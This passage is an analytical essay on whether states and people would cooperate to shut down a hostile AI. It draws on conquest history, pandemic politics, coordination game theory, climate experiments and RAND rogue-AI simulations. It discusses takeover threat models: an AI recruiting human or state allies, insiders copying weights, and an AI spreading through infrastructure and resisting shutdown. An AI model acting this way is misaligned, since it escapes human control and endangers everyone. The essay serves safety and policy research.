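Even so, the cooperation had limits. While the Soviet Union was helping to eradicate smallpox, it was secretly developing the virus as a weapon. The United States and Russia still hold official stocks of the virus. In 1996 governments agreed to destroy these by the end of June 1999, but they have repeatedly postponed doing so. Similarly, two governments might cooperate sincerely to contain a hostile AI while each kept a copy of its weights, either to study or because it expected the other to keep one.

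### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he had about 500 soldiers and faced an empire of millions. Two years later he captured its capital, Tenochtitlan, with an army made up almost entirely of native allies. The most important came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and fought for decades. The Tlaxcalans attacked the Spaniards when they first arrived, but joined them after failing to destroy them.

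Most written accounts of the conquest come from the winning side. In *The Aztec Empire*, a student essay on how the empire's subjects and neighbours defected, Gardiner notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population. These writers may therefore have understated how far Spain's native allies were pursuing their own plans.

In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force can take over a large region without overwhelming power. He disputes the view, which he considers simplistic, that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. His counterexamples are Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He thinks all three won because they had a modest advantage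 in technology, and because experience gave them better strategy and diplomacy than their opponents, who had never dealt with people like them.

Critics of this argument have mostly pointed to disease. Smallpox and other European diseases killed a large part of the native population, and a society losing most of its people may be unable to organise any defence. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso. He also argues that even if disease cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, Cortés was still badly outnumbered. This assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population, but its chain of command may collapse much sooner. Other critics think that he underrates the Spaniards' steel and horses, and the Portuguese ships. Kokotajlo says that reading several histories of the conquests did not change his overall opinion.

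The dispute about disease matters more for how strong an AI would have to be than for whether people would unite, because the Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés in 1519, before smallpox reached them. They did not see native Mexicans as a single side. They saw a familiar enemy that had been weakening them for decades, and a dangerous newcomer that might help defeat it. Judged by their own goals, they may have chosen well. The Spanish crown granted Tlaxcala privileges that other native states did not receive, although disease and colonial rule later devastated it too.

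The Tlaxcalans had just fought the Spaniards and knew they were violent, but still preferred them to the Aztecs. They did not know what the Spaniards would do to the rest of the continent, and an optimist can fairly reply that people today could read about it and would know that the AI was hostile. Even so, a government that feared invasion by its neighbour might make the same choice about an AI, especially if the AI had so far harmed only the neighbour.

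### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic both united and divided people within a few months. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus, which let researchers elsewhere start designing vaccines at once. By spring, governments had closed schools, borders and businesses at enormous cost, and most people complied. In many countries the public rallied behind its leaders.

States competed for supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany banned the export of masks in March 2020, even to other members of the European Union, before agreeing to a common European policy. The World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports by late April. Rich countries later bought up most of the early vaccine supply. In the United States, attitudes toward masks and vaccines became signs of party loyalty, and the US and Chinese governments blamed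 each other for the outbreak.

Where the virus came from was never settled. The possibility of a laboratory accident drew attention to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more lethal to study it. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that such work had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Few researchers do them, and by their account the benefits have been negligible. In August 2025 the research was still continuing largely unhindered around the world. The US government had become less willing to fund it, but there was little international coordination. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the pandemic may even have made a ban harder by making the subject partisan.

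### Soares's argument about warning shots

After the COVID-19 pandemic began, Soares advised people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, to treat biological risk as a practice run for AI. He told them that if they could not get governments to ban gain-of-function research after a disaster that had killed millions, they would not get governments to coordinate on AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) reports that they had achieved "approximately nothing".

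He thinks AI is a much harder case. He says only a handful of scientists who find gain-of-function research interesting are pushing for it, whereas enormous economic interests favour rushing ahead with AI, and the argument for expecting an AI catastrophe is more abstract. He has some sympathy with the hope that sensible advisers will be more senior by the next crisis, but doubts that such advisers have much influence. He says anyone relying on governments to recognise the danger must explain why governments would listen better in 2041 than in 2021.

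Several readers of the essay disagreed. One listed strong government responses to other dangers:

- The United States acted forcefully after September 11.
- Governments and companies fixed the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates from the year 2000.
- The US Nunn–Lugar programme paid to secure and dismantle weapons left over from the Soviet Union.
- Governments track asteroids that might hit the Earth.

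The reader suggested that governments respond better when harm is sudden, when it might affect decision-makers personally and when they already have a workable response. Another reader, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, had found it easy to have influence. A defender of Soares replied that these successes are irrelevant because AI is harder than anything governments have managed before.

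Soares's example is good evidence about prevention, because governments that had just suffered a catastrophe still failed to ban an obvious source of future ones. But most people who say "we would just shut it down" are picturing a danger that has already arrived. A better comparison for that is the spring of 2020, when governments did things that almost nobody would have predicted a few months earlier. Soares's example is a reason to expect little from governments after an alarming AI incident is over, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do while an AI was attacking the power grid.

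People can also easily reinterpret an incident once it is over. A reader's comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who pointed out in 2023 that calling an incident a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. Someone else can call the same incident a minor bug that engineers can easily patch, since by definition nothing terrible happened.

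### How governments use a shock

A shock can unite a country behind the wrong response. In Gallup's polls, President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% just before the September 11 attacks to 90% about ten days after them. NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time. But in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks, over the objections of France and Germany. *If Anyone Builds It* attributes the invasion to some US officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government and used the attacks as an excuse. Officials could also use a hostile AI as an excuse to seize a domestic company, or to strike a rival's data centres on the grounds that the rival must be behind the AI.

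Having a plan ready can also lead to good laws. In 1962 people learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. US Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing for drug reform since 1959, mainly because he objected to high prices. The scandal saved his bill, and since then American companies have had to prove that a new drug works before selling it. That requirement is still in force more than sixty years later, though it was not an obvious response to a drug that had harmed people.

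Governments can also learn from a disaster. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Within two years, thirteen countries signed a treaty that required enough lifeboats for everyone and a continuous radio watch. The First World War stopped the treaty from taking effect as planned, but later versions still govern shipping. Yudkowsky and Soares give aviation as another example. American investigators examine every airliner crash in great detail, and fatal accidents now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours.

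These reforms were fairly cheap for the industries concerned, which also wanted their customers to feel safe. Nobody had to stop building ships or aeroplanes. Rules that made AI developers report incidents or keep better logs would be similar. An order to switch off the most valuable AI systems would be much more like banning air travel, and no disaster has led to a comparable ban.

### Who might side with the AI

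Some people would have reasons to oppose a shutdown even if they accepted that the AI was dangerous. A hospital that used the AI to run its wards might ask for more time, as might a country whose banks depended on it. Delay would help the AI, even though that would not be their aim.

Others might be attached to the AI. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, but so many users protested that the company restored it to paying customers within days. Some of them described the old model as a friend. These users were objecting to a commercial decision, and there is no reason to think they would have defended a model that was trying to harm people. But someone who had talked to an AI every day for years might well trust its account of events over a government's.

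Owners and investors would have money at stake. Yudkowsky compares AI with nuclear weapons in an exchange that a reader of Soares's essay quotes. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because uranium is hard to obtain, the great powers wanted few others to have the bomb, and a bomb does not earn its owner a fortune. A more powerful AI might earn more money right up to the point where it became uncontrollable, and nobody knows where that point is. An owner could therefore sincerely believe that one more month of profits was safe.

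States might be the most important allies an AI could have, because they control territory and armies. A government losing a war, or expecting to lose one, might accept help from an AI that others were trying to destroy. It might also believe it could control the AI where others had failed. The AI could seek such allies, though some governments might approach it first.

A few people would object on principle to fighting a hostile AI. Some think that AIs may have feelings or interests and that destroying one could be a serious wrong. They could still support containing it, just as most people who believe in human rights accept that police may restrain a violent person. Others expect AIs to replace humans and do not regard that as a disaster. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has argued that people should prepare for this succession and not fear it.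 People who agree with him would not necessarily help an AI seize power by force, but some of them work in AI and could have access to the systems concerned.

The number of people who side with a hostile AI matters less than what they control. If 99% of people wanted it shut down, about 80 million would not. Nearly all of them would have no effect on the outcome, but one engineer with the right passwords might be enough to copy the weights, and one government to shelter them. However, a shutdown does not need 99% support if the developer still controls every copy.

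### What opinion polls can and cannot show

Polls suggest that most Americans would prefer AI companies to be more careful. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so readers should treat its choice of question with some caution, but the results are consistent with Gallup's.

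These majorities cross party lines, which supports the optimistic view, but COVID-19 shows how quickly that can change once politicians take opposing positions. The polls were also about systems that do not exist yet, and respondents gave up nothing by saying that companies should wait. Neither survey included a question about whether people would accept a week without electronic payments to stop an AI that had so far harmed only strangers, or whether they would still accept it if a rival country kept its own AI running.

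Polls also don't measure what the people in charge would do. One of Soares's readers ran a prediction market where people could bet on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Bettors put the chance at 7%. The public warnings from AI researchers in September 2026 make that look too low, but the researchers who spoke out are not necessarily the ones who could order a shutdown.

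## Why shared alarm may not lead to joint action

Two governments can agree that an AI is hostile, want it shut down, and still leave it running. A shutdown is expensive, and neither wants to pay for one that fails because the other did not join in.

### A shutdown game for two states

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each party wants to act if enough others will, but not otherwise. In a simple version with made-up numbers, a hostile AI runs on machines in two states. Unless both states shut their machines down, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each loses 100. A state that shuts down loses *c* through lost business and disrupted services, whether or not the other state joins in.

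If *p* is 0.3 and *c* is 10, a state can expect to lose these amounts:

| | The other state shuts down | The other state keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| It shuts down | 10 | 40 |
| It keeps running | 30 | 30 |

Both states would rather shut down together and lose 10 each than do nothing and lose 30. But a state that shuts down alone expects to lose 40, the worst result in the table. So each should shut down only if it expects the other to.

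A state's choice depends partly on how likely it thinks the other state is to shut down. Let *q* be that probability. If the state doesn't shut down, it expects to lose 100*p*. If it does, it loses *c* and still risks the catastrophe if the other state fails to act, so it expects to lose *c* + (1 − *q*) × 100*p*. Shutting down is better when *q* is greater than *c*/(100*p*).

If shutting down means a loss of 10 and the chance of catastrophe is 30%, a state needs to be only 33% confident that the other will join. If the chance is 12%, it needs to be 83% confident, although a joint shutdown would still leave both states better off. Below 10%, shutting down isn't worthwhile even if the other state is certain to join, so neither acts. States therefore need the most trust in each other when the evidence of danger is weakest, which is also when the AI may be easiest to stop.

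Cooperation is harder if one state can profit from the other's restraint. Suppose a state that keeps its AI running while its rival shuts down gains *g*, perhaps by taking over the rival's customers or pulling ahead of it militarily. A small gain raises how confident each state must be that the other will shut down before doing so itself. With a 30% chance of catastrophe and a gain of 10, the confidence needed rises from 33% to 50%. If the state that shuts down alone also loses 10 by falling behind, the confidence needed rises to 67%.

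Once *g* is greater than 100*p* − *c*, each state does better by keeping its AI running, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint shutdown to no shutdown. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 10, a gain of more than 20 creates one when the chance of catastrophe is 30%, but a gain of more than 2 is enough when the chance is 12%. Reassurance can solve an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state that fully believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

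An optimist can reply that nobody profits from a rival's restraint if everyone dies. With these numbers, if catastrophe is certain, the gain from cheating has to exceed 90 before it tempts anyone. The economist Scott Barrett makes a similar argument about the climate in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writing that when the benefit of avoiding a disaster is high enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". So rival states might well cooperate against an AI that they were nearly certain would destroy them both, but it is much less clear that they would if the chance were 12%.

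### Why private knowledge is not enough

Suppose the intelligence services of both states discover the AI separately and neither tells the other. Both governments know about the danger, but neither knows that the other does, so neither has much reason to expect a shutdown.

Even if everyone is alarmed, they may not know that the others are. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) illustrates this gap with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes. Each could already see a muddy forehead, but the announcement let them learn from each other's answers. Alice knows that if she were clean, Bob would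 have seen no mud and said yes the first time. He said no, so she must be muddy, and Bob reasons the same way about himself. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out, because neither would have known that the other had been told. His public announcement made the fact common knowledge, as a fire alarm does in Yudkowsky's account.

Messages are a poor substitute for a public announcement. The computer scientist Jim Gray gave the standard illustration, the coordinated attack problem, in 1978. Two generals, A and B, are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy might capture the messenger. A sends word to attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B won't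 attack without knowing the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that, and so on.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan did work, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the intended recipient must attack even if the message never comes. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest. The only plan left would use no messages, and then B would never hear of the attack.

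These generals insist on certainty. A government might settle for good odds, but the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that joint action can still fail. In his electronic mail game, adapted here to two governments, the first government discovers that the AI is hostile and its computer automatically sends a message to the second government's computer. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and each government can see how many its own computer has sent.

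Suppose the first government has sent one message and heard nothing back. There was a 1% chance that the message was lost and a 0.99% chance that it arrived but the reply was lost, so it is slightly more likely than not that the second government knows nothing and will do nothing. If the first government needs to be 83% confident that the second will act, it should not act. Suppose instead that the second government received the message and replied, but has heard nothing since. Its reply probably got lost, in which case the first government will not act, so the second should not act either. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through.

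This argument holds only if a government needs better than even odds that the other will join it before it acts. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, a government needs to be only 33% confident of that, and the chance that its unanswered message arrived is just under 50%. The two governments could then reasonably act together, though they might still fail to.

A go-between can help more than extra confirmations. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. If an international body sent the same warning to both governments, and each copy had a 99% chance of arriving, a government that received it could be 99% confident that the other had too, well above 83%, provided the AI had not corrupted the channel. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's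 conclusion still holds when more than two players meet in public but never all at once, so a round of bilateral summits might do less than one meeting that everybody attends.

Real leaders do act together without perfect common knowledge. At the Tehran conference in late 1943, Stalin promised Roosevelt and Churchill a Soviet offensive to coincide with their landings in France. The landings came on 6 June 1944, and the main Soviet offensive followed about two and a half weeks later. The two attacks did not need to start at the same moment. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that are often attainable in practice and are enough for parties who only have to act within some fixed time of each other.

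The assumptions about communication and reasoning are also strong. The classic version of the coordinated attack problem allows every link to fail in every round, which *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) calls a very weak model of communication. Strzalecki (2014) questions the usual assumption in game theory that people can reason without limit about what others believe. A president who has received a dozen confirmations probably won't worry about the thirteenth. The models are more useful as a warning about a crisis that lasts a few hours, when communications are poor and both governments need a lot of persuading.

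### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

Economists and biologists have tested how groups behave when everyone will suffer unless enough members pay to prevent it. They designed these experiments with climate change in mind, but shutting down a hostile AI would pose a similar problem.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they lost all of it with a probability they knew beforehand. Ten groups played at each of three risk levels. At 90% risk, five groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. One group reached it at 50%, and none did at 10%.

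The failures were sensible when the risk of losing the remaining money was 10%. A student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20, while one who paid nothing and took the risk could expect to keep €36. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because a student in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4. Half of the groups facing the 90% risk failed, even though everybody understood the danger and had enough money to prevent it.

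In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups almost always avoided a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. When they knew that a threshold existed but not where it was, cooperation collapsed.

Their follow-up paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, shows why with a game for groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. The group could buy only 100 of the cheap chips, so it also needed some expensive ones to avoid the loss.

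| Chips the group needed | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the 150th | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduced the risk by about one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment. A selfish player wouldn't pay €1 for that. But the chip was worth about €2 to the group, so the players were in a prisoner's dilemma. When the range narrowed to ten chips, even a selfish player would gain by buying an expensive chip once the group was close enough to the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg call the point where the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma a dividing line, and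 their players' behaviour changed sharply around it.

States confronting a hostile AI might not know how many data centres they had to close, or how soon. Closing one more data centre might make everyone slightly safer, but its owner would bear the whole cost. The experiments suggest that governments could still cooperate if they disagreed about whether the AI would kill thousands or billions, as long as they agreed on what they had to do to stop it.

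Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better information during the crisis would help groups reach their target in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They put 240 people in groups of six. Their game was similar to Milinski's, with $40 for each player and ten rounds, but players could announce proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Some groups knew that they had to raise $120. Others knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

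Of the groups that knew the target, 90% raised at least the required $120, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference, with 40% raising $120. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 70% did. There were only ten groups in each condition, so the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant. Only 20% of the groups with the more precise warning raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe, even though this was just $22 per person.

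Talking usually helps in these games, but it helps some players more than others. In earlier research that Hurlstone and colleagues review, players who knew the threshold mostly kept their pledges, while those who didn't pledged less than the group needed and then paid less than they had pledged. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication made cooperative players more willing to persist after a bad start but had no effect on committed free riders.

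Students playing for small sums are a rough stand-in for governments. Hurlstone's players took home about $20 on average. They answered to no voters, generals or shareholders, and nobody could gain a military advantage by holding back. Unlike the players, governments can sign treaties, inspect each other and punish cheats, and they have dealt with each other for decades. Some of these differences make cooperation easier and others make it harder, so a 90% success rate in a laboratory doesn't tell us how often governments would succeed. The comparisons between conditions are more informative, because states would also face the incentives that changed the students' behaviour. Uncertainty about the threshold reduced cooperation in both laboratories, and a simple calculation of the players' incentives explains why.

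### What makes joint action likelier

Joint action is easier when it needs only a few parties. If each party has an independent 90% chance of acting, two will both act 81% of the time, ten will all act 35% of the time, and twenty will all act only 12% of the time. Each party also needs more confidence in each of the others as the group grows. In a game where a state must be 83% confident that all nine others will act, it must be about 98% confident in each of them.

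This favours starting with the few states whose machines matter most. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that small groups of countries have used side deals to encourage less willing ones in global talks, though researchers see drawbacks as well as merits in small clubs. A deal between two states would do little good if the AI could keep running in a third.

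States can also agree beforehand on what will trigger a shutdown. For example, every member might agree to pause the affected data centres within six hours if independently held logs show an AI copying its weights to unauthorised machines. Such a rule gives governments a clear threshold to act on, even though they don't know exactly where the danger begins. It also creates some of the common knowledge they would otherwise have to establish during the emergency. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they all learnt the same rule. A government that saw the trigger would know what its partners were supposed to do, but not whether they would do it. Those partners might dispute whether the evidence met the rule, or decide that obeying it was too expensive.

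Verification helps to reduce that doubt and makes trust less necessary. In the game above, a state that shut down alone lost 10. Suppose it could check its rival within an hour and restart its own machines if the rival had cheated, losing only 1. With a 12% chance of catastrophe, it would then need to be 33% confident that the rival would shut down too, rather than 83%. Direct lines between governments also help, because they make it quicker to clear up misunderstandings. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

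None of this is enough if a state gains more by cheating than it would lose. The usual model for dealing with that problem is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It could take effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so a country could ratify without fear of making sacrifices alone. Barrett told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute". He thinks the Paris climate agreement fails to give them that.

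The Protocol also put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage, because members restricted trade in the chemicals with them. According to Duncan Brack, who studied these measures, the treaty also required members to list products that contained the chemicals and then to ban imports of them from non-members, unless a member had objected to the list. Non-members that could show they were following the rules were exempt. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) identifies two reasons for such measures. They give countries an incentive to join, and they stop outsiders from benefiting from members' efforts without contributing.

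Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* concludes that the treaty's trade measures did much to attract members. The negotiators later disagreed about whether that had been the main aim, and some thought it was a side effect of trying to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Both aims would make sense for AI, since a company facing a shutdown at home might move its model abroad.

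In the two-state game, a penalty works by cancelling the gain from cheating. If the chance of catastrophe is 30% and a state gains 30 by keeping its AI running alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 10 turns it back into an assurance game, in which a state should shut down only if it is confident enough that the other will. With a penalty of 15, it needs to be at least 67% confident.

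Copying the Montreal Protocol has two serious problems. Manufacturers found substitutes for most of the chemicals it restricted at a tolerable price, but there may be no substitute for the most capable AI. The treaty was also slow. According to an OECD history, the theory that the chemicals destroy ozone dates from 1974, and the treaty entered into force in 1989. Trade sanctions might persuade a government to join an agreement in the years before a crisis, but they are unlikely to persuade it within hours during one.

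### The danger of acting alone

A state could also overreact, by shutting down a harmless AI or attacking another country's data centres on mistaken evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A less sceptical officer might have helped to start a nuclear war.

Some false alarms are worth accepting. If each state loses 10 units in a joint shutdown but avoids a loss of 100 when the alarm is real, the states break even if one alarm in ten is real. But each false alarm would make officials and the public more doubtful of the next alarm, and a military strike could do far more harm than a shutdown.

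The risk grows with the number of parties who can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a well-meaning group will take a harmful action too often if any one member can take it. Each person estimates how much good the action would do and acts if the estimate is positive. Everyone makes random errors, so the person who acts is usually the one who most overestimated the benefits. For example, many people could have brought European rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought it harmless and imported a few in 1859.

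In one model, people independently estimate an action's value, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten. So if ten governments could each bomb a data centre that they suspected of running a hostile AI, a bad strike could be likely even if all of them were trying to protect humanity.

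Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block an action that requires everyone. Suppose a shutdown requires four governments to take part, and its true value is +1. The chance that at least one of them wrongly decides against it is then about 50%. The same four governments could therefore be too likely to launch a foolish attack and too unlikely to complete a sensible joint shutdown.

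One remedy is for the parties to share their evidence and vote. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, where they agreed on guidelines. If the parties can't talk, each can demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in the four-person example, under some further assumptions, each person should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 1, rather than more than 0. This would reduce the chance of a mistake from about 50% to about 9%. An action whose true value was 1 would still go ahead about 94% of the time.

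These figures assume that people make independent errors. Governments that relied on the same forged logs could all make the same mistake, and a vote would not protect them. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that lone dissenters seem to have done a lot of good. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, emphasizes this admission. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse applies only to people who don't allow for their own fallibility.

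An engineer who notices a hostile AI before anyone else could be in Ellsberg's position, and requiring her to wait for a majority might waste the best chance to stop it. But the risk of acting alone depends on what she or her government would do. A government that pauses its own data centres by mistake loses some money and can restart them, whereas bombing a rival's data centres can't be undone and the rival may retaliate. An agreement could therefore allow any member to pause its own machines at once, but require several members to check the evidence before anyone attacked machines in another country.

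## How officials responded in simulated AI crises

No government has yet had to fight an AI spreading across the world, but researchers have asked officials to rehearse it. In an exercise called Robot Insurgency, players advised the US president after a deadly cyberattack, first without knowing who was behind it and then knowing it was a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025.

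### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Each session lasted two hours. Players played the principals on the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

The 50 participants were 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations. RAND invited officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. One session had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

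The story took place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. It had two turns:

1. A huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide, but nobody knows who is responsible.
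2. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They aren't communicating with anyone, and nobody knows what they want.

### Incompatible responses

Players in every session debated who had carried out the attack, because the right response depended on the answer.

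| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, together with China | Necessary partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking China for close cooperation on securing its networks. Attribution, or establishing who or what carried out an attack, therefore had to come before any decisive response.

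This makes joint action harder than in the two-state shutdown game, where both states at least knew that the AI was hostile. Here the United States would not know whether China was its partner or its attacker. China would have the same problem if it had suffered a similar attack and suspected the United States.

This uncertainty could increase US losses. In a made-up example, the US loses 20 if it responds correctly, whoever is responsible. It loses 100 if officials mobilise against China when an AI is responsible, because the AI keeps spreading and they have antagonised the partner they need. It loses 70 if they cooperate with China when China is responsible.

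If officials think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be responsible, they should cooperate, because they can expect to lose 45 by cooperating and 60 by mobilising. Mobilising is better only if they are more than about 62% sure that China was responsible. At even odds, knowing who was responsible would cut the expected loss from 45 to 20, so officials should wait for investigators only if the delay adds less than 25 to the expected loss. A week's delay could easily add more than that if the AI was spreading in the meantime.

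The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. This is encouraging for optimists, since a government could start containing a hostile AI before it knew it was fighting one. But these are mostly measures the United States could take at home, and they would not remove copies of the AI running in other countries.

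The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards stronger preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Officials might therefore respond most forcefully when they are least sure who is responsible.

It can take a long time to identify an attacker, even a human one. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games describes seven sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games' scenario, China exploited public anger about AI in the United States and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. A rogue AI would be another possible culprit to consider.

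### Doubts about a shutdown

Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions doubted that the United States could shut down the vehicles, robots and control systems at risk on a wide scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to turn off only those. They wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug, in order of priority. Without one, they started from the government's standard list of critical sectors, which names whole industries, such as energy and health care, rather than specific machines to disconnect.

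The government would also need help from the companies that make and run these systems, including foreign companies, since many of the robots might be imported. The players were unsure how officials would order a targeted shutdown or coordinate it with the companies. Some wanted physical off switches, because an AI that had taken over a machine might disable a software switch. In two sessions, players raised concerns about security and civil rights if the government required shutdown switches in so many products. A switch that lets the authorities stop every car in a city would be a tempting target for an attacker.

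US states may already have some of the legal powers, but without clear rules for using them. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (October 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, explains that legislators wrote many state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. These laws often define a disaster broadly enough to cover any man-made threat to life or property. Many of these laws let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

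The Cato Institute worries mainly that governors could abuse emergency powers, and wants states to require objective, verifiable findings before a governor can use them against AI. Agreeing on the rules in advance could also make a justified shutdown faster, because a company would have less room to dispute the order. Cato points out that Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 emergency law during the COVID-19 pandemic, after the governor had used it. However, a governor can only close data centres in their own state.

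The players expected their emergency measures to do serious economic and social harm, but they couldn't estimate how much. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. These backups would limit the damage from the AI and make officials less afraid to order a shutdown.

### How the players responded to a known rogue AI

Once they learnt that an AI was responsible, players in every session said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. This is the exercise's best evidence that a hostile AI would unite rival states. They also wished the US and Chinese governments had already set up a back channel for such a crisis. The new US–China channel for AI incidents sounds close to what they had in mind.

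But the officials also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. A show of force to deter China could make it less willing to cooperate, especially if it was not yet convinced that an AI was to blame.

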